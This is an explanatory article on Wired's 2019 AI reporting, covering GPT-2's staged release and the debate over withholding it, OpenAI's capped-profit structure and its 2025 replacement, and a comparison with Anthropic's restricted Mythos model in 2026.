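# Wired's AI coverage in 2019: GPT-2, OpenAI LP, DeepMind's losses, deepfakes and facial recognition

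## Wired and the reporting of AI in 2019

Wired is an American magazine about technology and its effects on culture, business and politics. Condé Nast publishes it in print and online, and its editorial office is in San Francisco. When its writers covered artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019, it was still unclear how capable the technology had become and who would fund or restrain it. The descriptions of individual Wired articles below come from works that cite or discuss them, not from the articles themselves.

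Wired's readership was large and fairly well off. The University of Illinois Library's *Wired Magazine*, a guide for librarians who might want to write for the magazine, gives a print circulation of over 870,000 and a monthly online reach of 20 million. About 70% of readers were men, and most had a college degree. These numbers come from Wired's 2017 media kit for advertisers, so Wired had a reason to present its readership favorably.

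By 2019 advertisers mattered somewhat less to Wired, which had put up a paywall in early 2018. *How Wired has increased subscribers since it launched a paywall* (Roush, 2019) reports that the magazine sold over 100,000 digital subscriptions in the paywall's first year, compared with roughly 30,000 before. Many of those buyers paid an introductory $10. The editor-in-chief, Nicholas Thompson, argued that subscriptions freed reporters from writing clickbait, since the business now depended on work that readers loved. But bold headlines about AI evidently still sold subscriptions. MediaPost's *'Wired' Editor Reflects On Paywall's Status* names "The Genius Neuroscientist Who Might Hold the Key to True AI" as one of the eleven pieces that brought in the most subscribers.

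Thompson and his executive editor, Maria Streshinsky, had taken over in 2017 and made the magazine more critical than it had been under earlier, more optimistic editors. In Nieman Storyboard's *Wired’s executive editor seeks stories that reveal all faces of technology*, Streshinsky said, in effect, that they loved technology but had to be sure to examine its harms. She wanted more reporting from deep inside companies such as Google and Facebook, and she named AI as a subject with enormous consequences, good or bad.

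Tom Simonite did much of the AI reporting. He had been San Francisco bureau chief of MIT Technology Review before joining Wired in June 2017 as a senior writer on AI. He later became an editor at Wired and then left for the Washington Post. Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor* highlights two of his stories as a reporter, one about a text generator that led a video-game community in a disturbing direction and another about how Google forced out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

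Wired also ran op-eds in a section called "Ideas", which it invested in when its paywall went up. It asks outside contributors to argue a definite point of view in up to 1,000 words and to explain why they in particular should write the piece. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI methods then popular, wrote his much-cited essay on DeepMind's losses as an outside contributor, so it would be a mistake to cite its thesis as a finding by Wired's reporters.

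### What AI could and could not do

Most of the AI in the news was machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples or practice instead of following hand-written rules. The program was usually a neural network, a set of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.

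The most impressive results came from games. DeepMind, a London laboratory belonging to Google's parent company, relied on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The network receives a reward when it scores or wins, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actions that earned the reward more likely. AI Index (2018), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, lists DeepMind's 4–1 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and its 2018 agents that won more often than strong human players at a capture-the-flag video game. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, trained a system for the team game Dota 2 by having it play the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. In 2018 the system beat amateur teams but lost to professionals.

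Outside games, a Google system graded prostate cancer samples with 70% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for general pathologists. A Microsoft system matched human quality in translating one standard set of Chinese news stories into English. The survey warned that these achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". For example, a Go program could not play chess without retraining.

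Language was harder. On a set of school science questions that simple look-up methods get wrong, the best score rose from 27% to 42% during 2018. The questions typically had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. In the same volume, Francesca Rossi of IBM noted that question-answering systems could not sustain a dialogue and that common sense was still a challenge.

GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, was released in May 2018. By October the best system had closed about half the gap between the first published score and the level of a non-expert human. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) records that systems passed that human level in June 2019. GLUE's makers had already prepared a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, and within five months of its launch a Google model scored 88.9 on it, about a point below the human baseline. Sam Bowman, whose group at New York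 University developed both tests, said researchers were solving hard tasks about as fast as they could invent them. He added that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way". High scores could come from statistical quirks in the test data, and he knew of no fair way to measure the weaknesses he could plainly see. A reporter in 2019 could therefore accurately report both a superhuman score and a clumsy failure.

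GPT-2 is a language model, a system trained to predict the next word of a text. It generates text by adding each predicted word to the text and then predicting the next one. Neural networks can also produce deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. Facial recognition software, which identifies or verifies a person by comparing their face with stored images, was already sold commercially in 2019. OpenAI and DeepMind were both working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but nobody had achieved it.

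### The year's stories

- February: OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only a small version, with 124 million parameters.
- March: OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Investors' returns stop at a set multiple of their stake, and the rest goes to a nonprofit.
- March and April: Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it less than two weeks later.
- May: San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to ban city agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. OpenAI released a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters.
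- June: The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on deepfakes.
- August: DeepMind's accounts for 2018 became public and showed a heavy loss. OpenAI released a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters.
- November: OpenAI published the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) sets out the steps of GPT-2's release, which are an example of a staged release. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, and uses the time between to study misuse.

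### How four outlets framed AI

*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) provides the best evidence of how Wired's coverage compared with that of other outlets. It collected 3,098 articles from January 2010 to May 2021, of which 1,249 came from the Guardian, 701 from the technology site Gizmodo, 694 from Wired and 454 from the New York Times. An article qualified if it mentioned AI twice in the body, or once in the title or short description, so some of the articles barely discuss the technology.

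The researchers were looking for framing, the choice of which aspects of a story to emphasise, which can shape how readers understand it. No one could read 3,098 articles consistently, so they used word statistics to sort them. A program kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, reduced each to its dictionary form, and removed words that appeared in fewer than five articles or in more than 40% of them. It then weighted each remaining word by how distinctive it was. The standard version of this weighting multiplies a word's count in an article by log(N/n), where N is the number of articles in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. With 3,098 articles, each use of a word found in 50 of them counts nearly four times as much as each use of a word found in 1,000.

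Each article thus became a long list of weights, and a clustering method called k-means grouped articles with similar lists. The researchers settled on 14 groups, using a rule of thumb that looks for the point where adding more groups barely improves the fit. They then named each group after reading its ten most prominent words. For example, they gave the name "A.I. & Governance" to a group whose top words included "facial", "government", "recognition", "privacy" and "law". As a check, two people sorted 210 articles by hand and agreed with the program on the frame in 90% of cases.

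The table gives the 14 frames, with the risk that articles in each one mentioned most often.

| Frame | Articles | Most frequent risk (share of the frame's articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in culture | 691 | Data bias (22.4%) |
| Research | 564 | Data bias (30.7%) |
| Automated services and products | 298 | Surveillance (34.6%) |
| Governance | 294 | Data bias (69.4%) |
| Business | 236 | Data bias (30.1%) |
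| Technology development | 179 | Cybercrime and cyberwar (17.9%) |
| Entertainment | 130 | Data bias (20.8%) |
| Public discourse and information disorder | 113 | Information disorder (57.5%) |
| China and international competition | 112 | Cybercrime and cyberwar, surveillance (55.4% each) |
| Weapons | 110 | Data bias (55.5%) |
| Healthcare | 101 | Surveillance (40.6%) |
| Games | 100 | Cybercrime and cyberwar (14.0%) |
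| Automation of labour | 93 | Data bias (39.8%) |
| Autonomous vehicles | 77 | Cybercrime and cyberwar (23.4%) |

The yearly number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then declined. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, and found a first peak in 2019 and a far larger one in 2023. By both counts, 2019 was near the top of pre-ChatGPT interest in AI.

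Governance coverage changed most sharply. The four outlets ran 2 articles in that frame in 2012 and 84 in 2019, and the 2019 articles make up more than a quarter of all the governance articles in the eleven-year sample. Some of that rise probably comes from coverage of facial recognition, since "facial" and "recognition" are among the words that define the group.

Risk had also become a routine part of the coverage. Nguyen and Hekman built a dictionary of phrases for four "data risks" and found at least one of them in 54.9% of the 3,098 articles. (They give the count as 1,761, but 54.9% of 3,098 is 1,701.) Data bias, which covers discrimination by automated systems, came up in 931 articles and surveillance in 756. Information disorder, which includes fake news and deepfakes, came up in only 279. Because the method only detects phrases, a warning about privacy would count the same as a company's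 assurance that privacy is safe.

Nguyen and Hekman scored each article's tone by how close its words were in meaning to a starting list of positive and negative words. Gizmodo averaged 0.32, Wired 0.08, the Guardian −0.02 and the New York Times −0.15. Wired was slightly more positive than the newspapers, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. But the 0.23 gap between Wired and the Times is small compared with the variation within each outlet, where the standard deviation was 0.8 or more, so plenty of Wired articles were more negative than the typical Times article. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the newspapers' left-leaning politics made them more critical of technology companies. Subject matter might explain the difference just as well, since a technology magazine runs more articles about new products, which tend to use positive words.

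The sample has 1,098 authors, but a handful of what the researchers call "A.I. alpha journalists" dominate at each outlet. Cade Metz wrote close to 200 of the articles, split between Wired and the New York Times. The researchers also single out Simonite at Wired and George Dvorsky at Gizmodo for their high output, but give no figures for them. When so few people write so much, one reporter's habits, such as whom he calls for a second opinion, can shape a magazine's whole picture of a field.

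Whom a reporter quotes does seem to affect the coverage. Vicsek and colleagues had people read and code 208 articles from the three American dailies, published in 2021 and 2022. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% focused mainly on benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. The two groups probably covered different kinds of news, so the choice of sources may not explain the whole gap.

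The larger count does not show how Wired framed AI in 2019, because Nguyen and Hekman report frames and risks only for all four outlets together. For Wired alone, they give just the number of articles and the tone, over the whole period. Their frames are also close to topics, so an article praising San Francisco's ban and one criticizing it would share most of their vocabulary and land in the same group. The method does not capture an article's structure, the promises in its headline or the doubts in its last paragraph, and the researchers themselves call for closer qualitative reading alongside it. They also did not study audiences. Vicsek and colleagues note from earlier research that readers rarely adopt a news frame completely, because their education, values and experience of the subject interfere.

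## GPT-2's staged release and the "too dangerous" headline

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and, in the same post, declined to publish the full model. The post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages, or about 40 gigabytes of text. To screen out junk, the researchers used only pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three "karma", roughly upvotes minus downvotes. GPT-2 had largely the same design as OpenAI's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training text.

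GPT-2 could continue the opening of a text for a page or more in a matching style. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Its largest measured gain was on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the next word in a long passage. Perplexity, one way to score such guesses, is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where N is the number of words to guess and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct word. A model that always gave ten words, including the right one, an equal chance would score 10. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with 99 for the previous best system and about 1 to 2 for people. The gain looks far smaller when measured by accuracy. GPT-2 guessed 63% of the words correctly, up from 59%, while people get more than 95% right.

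OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, but published a technical paper, code for generating text and a model about 8% of the full size. It feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam. It called the decision "an experiment", wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model. It believed that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and allow time for discussion. OpenAI promised to return to the subject in six months but set no date for releasing the full model.

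### The embargo and the headlines

Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". In its post, OpenAI wrote of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and did not use the phrase "too dangerous". Other outlets used similar wording to Wired's, and some went further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cited one article titled "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

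Wired's headline is a fair summary of what OpenAI did, since OpenAI withheld the model and gave the risk of misuse as its reason. But it omits OpenAI's uncertainty, so a reader who saw only the headline would have thought that OpenAI had built a dangerous model. According to the technology news site The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe, and that it was more worried about text generators in general than about this one.

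OpenAI contributed to this. It had briefed selected journalists by email under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, which is why so many stories appeared on the same day. Embargoes are routine in science and technology reporting. But half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and The Next Web argued that this encouraged reporters to merge two separate stories.

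Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers he knew of had, and that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. OpenAI's post thanks several outside academics for comments on drafts, including Sam Bowman, a co-creator of the GLUE tests, but commenting on a draft doesn't require testing the model. Reporters who wanted a second opinion in February had few people to ask who had used it. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should therefore stop having babies.

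The Next Web had complained that "too dangerous" headlines damaged research and the credibility of the press. But when the full model came out in November, the site used the phrase in its own headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

### Four releases

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, when it published a second model with 355 million parameters. (It gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them to 124, 355 and 774 million.) The February post contains no plan for a staged release, although OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its "original" plan. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the May announcement as a revised stance.

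OpenAI released the small model in February so that researchers could experiment with it. It withheld the larger ones because larger models tend to produce more coherent text, which is more useful to propagandists. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried much less risk than the full one and that many other groups could already train something similar. It also considered the demand for beneficial uses and how much human effort it still took to get usable text.

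OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August. By then it had seen people use GPT-2 to complete computer code and correct grammar, and had found hardly any sign of misuse. Yet two of the three lessons it published with the model were reasons for caution, since people found the text convincing and software had trouble detecting it. The third was that OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it was achieving less and less.

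In November OpenAI released the full model. It reasoned that readers found the output only slightly more credible than the August model's, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that publication would help people trying to detect GPT-2's text. Other groups had released larger language models since August anyway. OpenAI said it completed the staged release partly to give future developers a full example of one.

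### How convincing and how detectable the text was

Most of the evidence is in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process. Its best-known figures come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. They used GPT-2 to continue real New York Times articles from the first paragraph or two, and kept the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Survey participants found the chosen stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger ones, which was statistically similar to the result for real Times articles. In August OpenAI had cited a wider gap, with 72% for GPT-2 in one group of readers and 83% for the Times.

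Selecting by hand reasonably imitates a propaganda office, where somebody would throw out the bad drafts, but it shows little about a spammer who posts everything the model produces. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to a range of 1 to 10.

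The average credibility scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two larger models was too small to distinguish from chance, and OpenAI used this to justify the November release. That reasoning holds only because the 774-million model, which brought the larger increase in credibility, was already public. OpenAI had released it in August, before the study's October write-up. All the stories were based on one news item, so the scores might be quite different for other subjects, such as health rumours.

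The participants' comments are more worrying than the averages. One reader noticed that a story about two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea made no sense. But many participants spotted errors or missing sources and then explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none of them indicated that a machine might have written the story.

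OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to distinguish GPT-2 output from web text. It correctly labeled about 95% of a test set with 5,000 passages of each kind, where guessing would get 50%. OpenAI estimated that a system in real use would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector erred on 5% of both kinds, it would catch 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six accusations would be false. Short texts were harder to classify, and so was output from a model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower set of texts. The accuracy of one simpler detection method fell to 76% on output from a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

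### The search for misuse

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report finding talk there of misusing GPT-2, but no direct misuse and no sharing of clearly malicious code. Those who discussed misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI believed the talk was "due to media attention following GPT-2's initial release", and it had declined by mid-May.

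If that is right, the publicity interested would-be abusers more than the small public model did, and OpenAI had arranged much of that publicity. The talk faded along with the news, which fits this explanation, but OpenAI published no counts of posts by date, so outsiders can't check it. The monitoring was also likely to miss governments and professional criminal groups, which, as OpenAI acknowledged, would not discuss their plans on a public forum. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

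Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested how extremists could use GPT-2 by fine-tuning separate versions on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. Each version produced propaganda that mostly kept to its ideology, though the white supremacist one once attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to attacks on Islam. The experiment did not test whether anyone wanted to use GPT-2 to write propaganda, which human volunteers already did for free.

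Cornell and Middlebury were both official partners of OpenAI. OpenAI's standard agreement for sharing the model required partners to submit manuscripts 30 days in advance and get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The published results reflected poorly on GPT-2's safety, so there is no sign that OpenAI used this power to hide bad news. Still, OpenAI controlled much of the research about the release while also having to decide on it.

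### The rebuild at Brown

When OpenAI published the August model, it could still say that nobody had publicly released a language model as large as the full GPT-2. Within the month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, had rebuilt the full model and put their version online, partly to show that it was possible. They titled their account "We replicated GPT-2 because you can too". Wired reported on the rebuild, and Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He considered large language models the best available tools for spotting text that the same models had written.

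Another student, Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Persuading him could not keep the technology private if even one other person refused to hold back. OpenAI had kept the full model secret for about six months, and the people who ended that secrecy had no backing from a large company or a government.

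### For and against withholding

Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that OpenAI should publish the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about Photoshop protects people from doctored photographs in a way that knowing about bombs does not protect them from bombs. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew that photographs could be faked. Zhang concluded that the best defense against a deceptive technology is to make its power as widely known as possible.

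Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be a threat. OpenAI's showpiece was a news story about English-speaking unicorns, which it had chosen from several attempts. Zhang pointed out that the absurd premise makes absurd sentences harder to notice, and that the unicorns are named after their single horn but then described as having four. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

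Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He argued that photographs usually support claims already made in words. If readers can no longer trust words, the remedies are unpleasant: websites could verify everyone's identity and give up anonymity, or people could listen only to those they already trust. He worried most about fake grassroots support. Someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with false comments against net neutrality, which were detectable because they followed nearly identical templates. A language model could write each one differently at almost no cost.

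Zelikman nevertheless expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear within a few months, and he conceded that rich companies and governments could build their own. He thought the delay was worthwhile because it gave lawmakers and researchers time to think. He and Zhang therefore disagree about whether public awareness makes people skeptical enough and whether a few months is long enough to prepare anything. The Cornell comments count against Zhang on the first question, though the participants had not been warned about text generators. The delay did produce studies of credibility and detection, which bear on the second question, but the accounts of the release mention no resulting law.

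The EFF objected to the process and to OpenAI's vocabulary. OpenAI had called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, waits for a repair and then publishes. GPT-2's "flaw" was that people believe what they read, so there was no company to tell and no repair to wait for. OpenAI had also set no date for publication, which is the purpose of responsible disclosure. The November release resolved the complaint about the date, but the rest of the objection stands. OpenAI itself soon began to use the term "staged release" instead.

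The EFF also wanted academics to have the full model, and complained that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of dangers rather than a risk assessment. It feared that other laboratories would use OpenAI's secrecy to justify their own. Several copied the approach within months, including the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence with its news-writing model Grover. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

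### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* named GPT-2 as the last such case. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, including Jack Clark, who had explained the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director.

The evidence was much stronger this time than in 2019, when nobody had a comparable list of concrete harms to debate. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. In a test on the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), while Anthropic's previous model wrote two in several hundred attempts. The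 UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, although the systems it attacked had almost no defenses. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said, however, that many cybersecurity professors regarded all this as more of the same.

The delay also had a clearer purpose. Anthropic's partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, could fix the flaws Mythos found in their software before attackers learned of them. The analogy with responsible disclosure, which was strained for GPT-2, fits this case rather well.

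On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and its users could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking or most biology and chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager admitting that this would block some legitimate work at first.

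Three days later a US export-control order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company responded by suspending both models for everyone, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. The June release came only nine weeks after the April announcement, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date.

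Gary Marcus, who had criticized DeepMind in Wired in 2019, thought Anthropic was repeating OpenAI's GPT-2 trick with Claude Mythos. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* he pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had signed the GPT-2 post, and he summed up the method as "scare, hype, release". The publicity did help both companies, but his slogan omits a difference between the two releases. OpenAI eventually published the model it had withheld, with nothing to stop misuse, while Anthropic put filters on its public model and still restricts the version without them.

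Reporters also applied the old phrase to the new model. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) describes Mythos in a photo caption as a model Anthropic deemed "too dangerous to release". In November, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) put the same words in quotation marks in its headline, on a story about employees' fears of even stronger, unreleased systems. The phrase has also been wrongly attributed to OpenAI. Marcus refers to OpenAI's "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", and The Decoder, putting the phrase in quotation marks, writes that OpenAI "declared" the model "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's February 2019 post does not declare this, and the words came from headline writers.

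## OpenAI's capped-profit company and DeepMind's losses

In 2019 neither OpenAI nor DeepMind earned much from outside customers, yet both needed more money every year for computers and researchers. DeepMind could rely on its parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google. OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations. On 11 March, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company that could raise money from investors.

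### How OpenAI LP worked

OpenAI (2019) wrote in its announcement that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Kahn (2019) reports that the computing for its Dota 2 system had probably cost millions, and that OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, had earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had reduced his commitment and left the board in early 2018. OpenAI also paid market rates for computing, unlike laboratories inside companies with their own cloud businesses.

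OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, who could share in the profits but did not run the company. The nonprofit was the general partner, and its board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement putting OpenAI's charter before their financial interests, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

The board had eight members, three of whom worked for OpenAI. Only a minority of members could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Reid Hoffman sat on the board while his charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether a foundation's stake counted as a board member's own.

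OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and only profits above the cap went to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $500 million. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. That was roughly OpenAI's prediction, as it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

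OpenAI had no product that would earn this money. It wrote that it would focus exclusively on developing technology and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after building safe AGI.

### Rivalry with Google, and the reaction

According to Vice, Wired reported that OpenAI made the change to compete with corporate research groups such as DeepMind. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name any competitors, but Wired's explanation fits the circumstances Kahn describes, since OpenAI was bidding against Google for the same researchers without revenue from a search business to pay them.

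Vice was much harsher, writing that OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists and mocking the caps as "extremely modest". Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine for the charity sector, asked whether to call the arrangement "partial inurement". American tax law forbids inurement, which is when a charity's earnings benefit its insiders. The joke isn't a legal argument, because a charity may own a business that pays investors. But it was about the arrangement's weak point, which was that the people deciding what served humanity would include some who stood to profit from the decision.

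The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan set out both sides the day after the announcement in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. Supporters generally thought AGI had a serious chance of arriving soon. They argued that OpenAI would need expensive hardware to have any influence over it, and that investors would fund this only if they could expect a return. Opponents felt betrayed and asked what would stop OpenAI from restructuring again, for example by raising the 100-times limit on returns to 1,000 times.

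Irpan thought OpenAI's defenders and critics were arguing about different things. The defenders kept explaining OpenAI's reasoning, but the critics understood it and doubted that OpenAI believed it. Many of the critics had also disliked the publicity around GPT-2 and saw the new company as more of the same. Irpan was mildly in favor. He thought that if AGI did not arrive, some venture capitalists would lose money and the world would get some interesting research.

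### Microsoft's billion

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The investment was not part of the first round, so the 100-times limit did not automatically apply, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and could take a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet done so.

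Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Four months earlier, OpenAI had planned to put off commercial products until after AGI. Brockman saw no contradiction, because OpenAI could refuse to license anything that would harm its mission. That was a formal safeguard, but it would be hard to use against a company that supplied the money and the computers. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had never trusted the nonprofit and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

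*OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made that prediction at a conference in October. He also stressed that Microsoft had paid in cash rather than in credits for its Azure cloud service. Brockman said at the same event that OpenAI would run its projects exclusively on Azure, which makes the difference between cash and credits smaller.

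### The end of the cap

OpenAI had expected later investors to accept lower caps than the first investors did. The Economist reported in 2023 that the 100-times cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025, as the critics Irpan described had guessed it would. At that rate, it would double about every four years and pass 1,000 times in the thirteenth year.

The increases soon became irrelevant, because in May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would replace capped returns with ordinary stock. He argued that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong competitors. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because if competition really made enormous profits unlikely, the cap would cost investors almost nothing and they would have little reason to want it removed.

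OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It had earlier planned to separate the company completely from the nonprofit, but The Decoder reports that it gave up that plan for a hybrid. The company is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must by law pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the stock, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years.

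This trade leaves the nonprofit better off unless OpenAI succeeds on the scale it predicted in 2019, which is the case the cap was meant for. Suppose OpenAI would have owed its capped investors and employees at most $500 billion. If it eventually had $400 billion in profits to distribute, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement, but would get $104 billion from its 26% stake. If it had $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the old arrangement, but would get $1.3 trillion from the stake. These figures ignore the warrant and any dilution from later share sales.

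The nonprofit did gain money it can use sooner. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued its stake at about $130 billion and promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. Taylor chairs OpenAI's board, so he is praising his own company when he describes the result as the industry's strongest mission-focused governance.

On paper the Foundation still controls the company, because it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But when the restructuring closed, the two boards had nearly the same members. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board, and a second director was due to do the same within a year. Directors who sit on both boards may find it hard to object to their own decisions. The Foundation's wealth also now rises with the company's share price,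 which OpenAI presents as an advantage.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and its stake was worth about $135 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032, but lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over the company's move away from its origins. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

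### What the research costs now

OpenAI's accounts leaked in June 2026. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the main figures from audited documents, which the Financial Times verified.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of providing its services | 2.65 | 7.50 |
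| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Loss from operations | 8.78 | 20.92 |

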